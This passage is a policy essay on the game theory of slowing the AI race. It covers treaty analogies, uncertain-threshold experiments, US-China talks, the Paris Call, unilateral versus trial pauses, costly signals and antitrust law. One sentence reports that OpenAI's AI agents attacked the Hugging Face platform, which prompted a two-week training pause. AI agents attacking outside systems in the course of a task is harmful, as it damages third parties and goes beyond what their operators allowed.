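It is hard to tell how much the fund and the trade measures each contributed, because they arrived within a few years of each other and substitutes were getting cheaper. The underlying game was also easier than an AI race. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country made cuts. The largest consumer therefore stood to gain from restraint whatever the others did. A country outside the agreement also could not use CFCs to dominate the countries that had given them up.

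Chips are the closest equivalent to the CFC trade. Members of an AI agreement could sell advanced chips only to each other, which would penalise outsiders and slow them down. This would work best while members controlled nearly all the supply, but China's own chip industry is making that less likely if China stays out.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Countries need less outside pressure to cooperate if they know that crossing a certain threshold will cause a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth enough to them. As Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the threat of catastrophe then enforces the agreement, because each country will do its part as long as the others do theirs.

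In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea on groups of ten people. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. For every chip anyone gave up, each of the ten players received €0.05. If the group gave up fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

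A fair share was 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost a player €6 and brought back €0.75. If the others gave 135 chips, contributing a fair share was clearly worth it, because the player paid a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15. If the others gave almost nothing, a contribution was wasted. The game is therefore a stag hunt with ten players. Most groups coordinated successfully, both when the loss was known to be €15 and when it was uncertain and could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

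Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each additional expensive chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who gives up the chip, which costs them a net €0.95. The group gains €1.50 from the lower risk and €0.50 from the chip's payout, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Players in such games tend to pledge less than they propose and give less than they pledge. Other experiments suggest that people contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none, but often too little to avoid disaster.

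In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Theory predicts that players will cooperate when the uncertainty is below a certain level and fail to cooperate when it is above that level, and the results strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, the dividing line is a range about 16 chips wide, because at that width each expensive chip reduces a player's expected loss by about as much as it costs.

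AI developers seem to be well on the wrong side of that line. The dangerous capability might be hacking, designing pathogens or improving AI itself, and nobody knows how far current systems are from the dangerous level of any of these. A developer that stops a month earlier than it wants to will probably not affect whether disaster happens, just as one more chip probably made no difference in the experiment.

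However, cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential disaster is worse. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, one more chip would be worth €1.50 to the player contributing it, and even a selfish player would contribute when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Developers who believed that AI could kill everyone might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. But AI developers would also have more reason to hold out than the players in these experiments, who couldn't win a prize or get ahead of one another.

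Governments could also agree on a limit, such as the ceiling on training in the MIRI draft. A limit is much easier to see than a hidden danger, but agreeing on one isn't enough. Players facing an uncertain threshold could also propose targets, but little happened to anyone who fell slightly short. An agreed limit works like a known threshold only if crossing it reliably has serious consequences for the offender, for example because the others start racing again or cut off its chips.

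### Talks between the United States and China

The two countries whose restraint matters most have so far agreed mainly to talk. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, is quoted as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

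Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

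Only the two countries take part, and they have not announced any conditions under which others could join. Neither has promised to slow development. A limit on how armies use AI could prevent some disasters, but a country can keep to it while developing AI as fast as it can. The incident channel may be more useful, since rivals in a stag hunt need a way to check that an alarming event was an accident and not a breakout.

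Just before the November meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade, but a country could escape the restrictions by joining. There is no agreement China could join to regain access to the chips.

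### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which may explain the difference, but Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister had not signed.

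*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. So even if every signatory kept its word, the agreement would leave out one of the three leading American developers and the companies that make the best Chinese models.

The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents. The signatories set no common limit on risk, as Stanciuc points out, and no minimum number of participants.

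Signers of these promises give up much less than they would by slowing down, so the promises are easy to sign, and a signature is weak evidence that the signer would accept a pause. There is no penalty for staying out, so another signature puts no more pressure on Google or China. The work on shared evaluation methods could still be useful later, because members of a stricter agreement would need to agree on how to measure a dangerous capability.

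### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain has not announced a list of members, any binding limits or a condition for the compact to take effect.

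The G20 is a better size for the problem than the United Nations, and nearly every state that could soon build frontier AI is represented in it, either directly or through the European Union. But it works by consensus, so a reluctant member can insist on weaker terms. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on the plan, calls it a "coalition of the willing" and says it will have to bridge American reservations and Chinese ambitions.

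An agreement among only the willing states would avoid the veto, but it could end up like the group of four in the ten-actor example, or do worse if outsiders used the time to gain ground. Britain could instead ask willing states to sign up now to strict limits that would take effect only once the United States, China and the main chip-making countries had joined. The early signatories would lose no ground while they waited, and Washington and Beijing would each know that the limits would bind neither of them unless both signed.

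## Who slows down first

A company that slows down before its rivals loses ground at once, unlike a government that signs a treaty with a delayed start. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down briefly in 2026. That autumn, people who agree that AI could kill everyone argued about whether any company should stop alone.

### Four first moves

A company or country that wants a slower race can begin in one of four ways:

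- stop for good, whatever the others do
- stop for a trial period, and start again if nobody follows
- promise to stop once the others do
- negotiate a joint stop, so that everyone slows down together

An actor that stops for good gets S, the payoff for holding back alone, for as long as its rivals keep racing. A trial pause limits that loss to a few weeks or months. An actor that only promises or negotiates gives up almost nothing until the others act, so its offers are safe to make but hard to believe. Amodei may well have meant it when he said in January that he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, but an executive who wanted to race and felt sure that the others would never stop could have said the same.

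### When a costly step is convincing

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state that prefers cooperation can prove it to a suspicious rival by making a sacrifice that a state with good intentions would accept but one with bad intentions would not.

In the earlier worked example, a worried actor, which puts the loss from disaster at 500, holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same, while an unworried actor, which puts the loss at 100, races regardless. Suppose everyone knows that a lab's rival is worried, but the rival sees only an even chance that the lab is worried too. The rival needs 72% confidence that the lab will hold back before it does so itself, so it races. The lab expects this and races too, even if it is worried.

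Before the two choose, a worried lab can show its rival that it is worried by visibly giving up some of its own payoff, for example by delaying. If this persuades the rival to hold back, a worried lab also holds back and gets 50 instead of −60, so it would give up as much as 110 to persuade the rival. An unworried lab would race against the rival it had fooled and get 80 instead of 20, so it would give up at most 60. The rival therefore learns nothing if the lab gives up 40, because both kinds of lab would do that, but it can conclude that a lab that gives up 80 is worried.

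The numbers change if the rival might be determined to race. Suppose there is only an even chance that it would respond to any step, and the lab can go back to racing if it doesn't. A worried lab would now give up as much as 55 to take a step, and an unworried one as much as 30. Neither would sacrifice 80, but a step that sacrifices 40 is now convincing, because only a worried lab would take it. A small sacrifice can therefore be good evidence when it seems unlikely to work, because a cheat is less likely to gain from it.

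Slowing down first gives a rival an advantage only if the rival was going to race anyway or attributes the step to something other than restraint. In 1956, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. In 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was much harder to dismiss, because a surprise attack on the West would have needed those tanks. Kydd argues that a series of such steps persuaded Western leaders that Soviet intentions had changed.

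A company can best prove its honesty by taking steps that would burden a dishonest company more. A six-week delay sets both kinds back equally. Outside evaluators who work inside a company are a minor nuisance if it is honest, but they take away the secrecy it would need to cheat. In theory, an honest company can therefore prove itself with less sacrifice by admitting evaluators than by delaying. But evaluators can only confirm that the company is keeping its promises, and those promises may still allow it to race.

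### Keeping a lead to spend on safety

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued against relying on companies to stop alone. He calls the opposing view SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if the race would continue without them, employees who do should quit, and countries that do should restrict AI even if others carry on.

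Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, his name for everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps. The careful companies first get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

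An invented example shows why a careful company could do better by keeping its lead and using it for safety work later than by stopping now. Suppose the company is six months ahead of its careless rivals, and the chance of disaster is 40% if one of them reaches superintelligence first. Each month of the lead that the careful company spends on safety lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points, so spending all six months lowers it to 15%. If the company stops now and nobody follows, a careless rival gets there first and the chance is 40% again.

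Resignations could do similar damage. If the most safety-minded employees left, and the company then had only a 50% chance of using its lead for safety, the risk would rise from 15% to 27.5%. This is why Alexander objects to telling such people to quit.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argues that companies need a lead and some market power to reduce the risk, because monitoring more and delaying when something looks dangerous are both expensive. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. His argument matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

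Plan C also requires the company to know when to stop. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back. A company following Plan C has to judge the risk correctly while moving as fast as it can. If it stops a month too late, the rest of its lead may be worthless.

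Mowshowitz agrees that a large share of the good outcomes may come without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks, since the same action can help both. Raising public awareness, for example, might lead to a treaty, and could make careless companies more careful even if it didn't. He expects extreme versions of SURA to harm Plan C and reasonable ones to help it, though he isn't sure.

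### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander chose to attack a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. If others don't follow, the lab resumes training.

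To compare this with Plan C, suppose that a worldwide pause would cut the risk in the example to 5%. If a six-week trial fails, the careful company's lead shrinks from 6 months to 4.5, which raises the risk from 15% to about 21%. The next table shows how likely the others must be to follow for each kind of pause to be safer than racing.

| Careful company's position | Stop for good | Six-week trial |
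|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, certain to spend it on safety | 71% | 38% |
| Six-month lead, even chance of spending it on safety | 36% | 12% |
| Three-month lead, certain to spend it on safety | 36% | 22% |

The trial requires much less optimism about rivals in every row. But 38% is still a high threshold, so someone who trusts the leading company to use its lead well and thinks its rivals would ignore a pause should side with Alexander. People who doubt either point have more reason to agree with Irving.

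A promise to stop once others do gives up no lead, but Irving doesn't think it is better than a trial. To keep the promise, a company would have to decide that its rivals had really stopped, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about their strategy, and companies don't usually act on that kind of evidence. If a rival cancels one large training run but continues with several small ones, for example, executives with sales targets will say it hasn't stopped. A company that pauses alone avoids this question at first, and can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects.

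At the end of the trial, the company must decide whether the others have followed. By then it is losing money every week, so it is again easy to conclude that they have not. Setting the test in advance would help. For example, the company could say that it will resume on a certain date unless two named rivals have let outside evaluators confirm that they are not training anything larger than their current models.

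### If every leader thinks it is the careful one

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C with a nationalist post by an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander is thoughtful and the entrepreneur is belligerent, but Buterin finds that they propose essentially the same plan. Both hold that powerful AI is dangerous and that their side, being the good one, should hurry to build it before the bad side does.

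The objection is about what happens when everyone reasons this way. Buterin appeals to an old moral rule, which Alexander himself once defended, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In the example above, the argument was that the careful company should keep racing because its rivals would be more dangerous. If two companies each believe this about the other, both race, which is the trap behind Tan's "saviour premium". A Chinese company that fears American domination can make the same argument, and Buterin has some sympathy with developers in China who release their models for anyone to use.

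Alexander replied that he too prefers a bargain that benefits everyone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. But if both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He opposes war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

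This answers part of Buterin's objection well. Both sides in a war usually claim to be right, and sometimes one of them is. Outsiders can also check some of the evidence about AI companies, such as how much they spend on safety or what they do when a test goes badly. Buterin's point is stronger as a warning to the companies, which are poor judges of whether they are the careful ones.

Pace offers other analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its rival is building one.

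The two sets of analogies differ in whether joining adds to the danger. Ukraine's defence doesn't create the threat that Ukraine faces, but the second militia is itself a threat. In the earlier entry condition, r is low or negative for Alexander's examples and high for Pace's. For an AI company, r depends partly on whether its progress speeds up everyone else's. If it does, the company is using up time that it hopes to save for safety work later.

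### How fast followers catch up

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage by Amodei saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, a six-month lead over all rivals would be unusual, and the three-month row of the table is closer to reality. A shorter lead weakens the case for Plan C because the leader has less time to use.

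Followers may also slow down when the leader does. If half of their progress comes from copying the leader, a six-week pause shortens its lead by only three weeks. In the first row of the table, a trial then needs only a 24% chance that others will follow, down from 38%. Nobody knows how much progress comes from copying, and the share probably differs between a rival American lab with its own research and a small company that imitates released models.

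The value of each month is just as uncertain. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are far more useful to study, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, that making the risk very small would take many years. If so, no company or country has a lead long enough to solve the problem alone, and a few months matter mainly if they help bring about a wider agreement.

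### Whether leaders would spend their lead

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy, as quoted in the post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" when it has a lead. The delay lasts until the company either has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or no longer has a lead. Anthropic has therefore moved from something like stopping regardless of what rivals do to a written policy of using a lead for safety.

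In the post's scenario, Anthropic has to keep this promise with a two-month lead while losing perhaps $2 billion of its market value every day, or about $120 billion over the two months. The author expects the company would be under enormous pressure and would probably try the cheapest fixes first. This fictional scenario shows how expensive Plan C could become just when a company needed to carry it out.

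Real delays provide limited but useful evidence. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Kahn reported in August (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). A company that stops after an accident may be protecting itself from another, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI would give up a lead before anything went wrong.

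Anthropic's next delay is better evidence. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no accident forced the decision. Amodei said the delay could be longer if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

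The company has already taken these actions. In the essay, Anthropic also promises to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company describes this as an experiment, so it could drop the rule without breaking its word. Other statements are even weaker. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but rivals and regulators cannot see what a company believes, so they could not tell whether the condition had been met.

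Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he expects AI's benefits to be large. Someone with that view could still delay for six weeks, so the delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed for safety, but weak evidence that it would give up its whole lead.

### Whether a first move brings others along

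A first move can spread through trust, as in Kydd's theory, or through competition for staff, which Amodei hopes will drive a "Race to the Top." When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

This only works for practices a company can adopt without losing its place in the race. Some engineers may choose an employer because it lets in outside evaluators, but fewer will choose one because it is falling behind. Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence, and that staying ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and encouraging others to join both. He adds that a company could set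 an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect would be weaker.

The events of 2026 offer a partial test. In July, employees of AI companies signed a petition on pacing the frontier. It didn't bind their employers. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay, which set out three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
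- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with them. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the call to slow down by that evening. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains from a race whoever wins.

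On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to change that by making rules binding (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

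So within three weeks of Anthropic's commitment, several rivals had accepted a weaker version of it. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the companies also wanted to please the president and had to explain a recent accident. They agreed to more checking, which is a small burden, and the accord did not make any of them slow down.

OpenAI's next proposal did concern speed. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The proposal is an offer to negotiate a joint stop and doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down if the others refuse.

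A joint limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, can make it much better at writing software without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push labs towards reinforcement learning.

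Kaplan's criticism is reasonable, and publishing the figures was a small first step that didn't require OpenAI to act. But the exchange supports Irving's view of conditional promises. Two companies that say they want to slow down still have to agree on what slowing down means, and either can keep racing until they do.

### How much time the steps buy

Lifland estimates how much each step would delay both AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

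| Step | AI research | White-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. Amodei proposes putting the longer wait into law and letting a regulator extend it. Lifland's estimate for that wait assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The effects build up because each model helps make the next one, so a wait at every stage has more effect than a single delay of the same length.

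By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably slightly too low. The delay happens only once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the model they train in January should be better than the one they would have trained in November.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are. If he is right, Anthropic has given up a lot for very little extra time, and the delay makes most sense as a signal to rivals and governments. But if Anthropic's own progress also slips by only a few days, it has lost less ground than the announcement suggests, and the signal is less convincing to rivals. To be more convincing, it would have to stop some of its research as well, as in Irving's stricter version of a pause.

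### Pausing to convince China

Lifland proposes a national version of Irving's trial. He argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, but go as slowly as it can without losing.

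By Kydd's reasoning, Beijing would learn more from a real pause than from another summit. The American government has said for years that it must win, so Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. A country that only wanted to win would be unlikely to give up months of a lead that may be no longer than a year. Chinese officials could still attribute the pause to something else, such as a shortage of electricity or a secret military project, so the United States would have to let them check that the research had stopped.

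The argument against a pause is that a failed attempt uses up time that may be more useful later. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, a three-month pause could use up a quarter to a half of it. The United States would then have less room to slow down when its systems were closer to being dangerous. China's leaders might also be much harder to convince than American politicians, since restraining a country's own companies is easier than trusting a foreign power. Whether the pause is worth the risk depends on how likely China is to respond, and Lifland's plan would at least test this. A short pause would use up less of the lead but leave less time to negotiate.

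### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law makes it risky for American companies to agree among themselves to slow down. It prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a court could treat a joint delay of better products as such an agreement. Amodei's September essay says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

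Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress.

Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2004, Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors it would raise its prices, but would go back to cutting them if the other publisher didn't respond. The Federal Trade Commission called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. Its offer was a lot like a trial pause, but it concerned prices, and nobody knows how a court would treat an offer to delay a dangerous technology. Company lawyers would certainly worry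 about it. A company takes the least legal risk if it stops for good and asks for nothing in return, but it also falls furthest behind its rivals.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work until they have suitable precautions. In one version, the pauses are voluntary and depend on public pressure. In others, developers agree in advance to pause, share a single auditor, or have to pause by law. Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as an obstacle, but the legal requirement avoids it because companies that obey a law aren't colluding.

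Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules, or the government could supervise a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants some legal protection. Antitrust law is therefore a reason for companies to involve the government, but it doesn't excuse doing nothing, because it has never stopped a company from slowing down on its own.

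### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

The companies asking for a slowdown are mostly the ones in the lead, which makes their critics suspicious. David Sacks, a technology investor, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself.

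A joint slowdown could be profitable. The leading labs spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, so an agreement to spend less would save them all money and give them more time to earn a return on the models they had already built. Amodei's September essay says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means this as reassurance, but a cartel also lets its members hold back without losing ground to each other.

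Companies have misused such agreements before. In 1969, the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce smog. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Judges and voters have good reason to be wary when competitors say they should all slow down for the public's benefit.

Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on what it restricts. If every developer must pay $20 million for audits, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, while a start-up may have to close. A limit on frontier capabilities instead holds back the leaders while everyone behind them catches up, so a company that only wanted to protect its position would be foolish to ask for one, unless the rule also kept followers from reaching the limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it wouldn't delay a company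 well behind the leaders.

Kahn replies to Sacks that plenty of industries have thrived under safety regulation. Even a selfish slowdown might make the public safer, since races with fewer firms are less dangerous in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A government could reasonably demand something in return for allowing a joint slowdown, such as proof that the companies were spending the extra time on safety.
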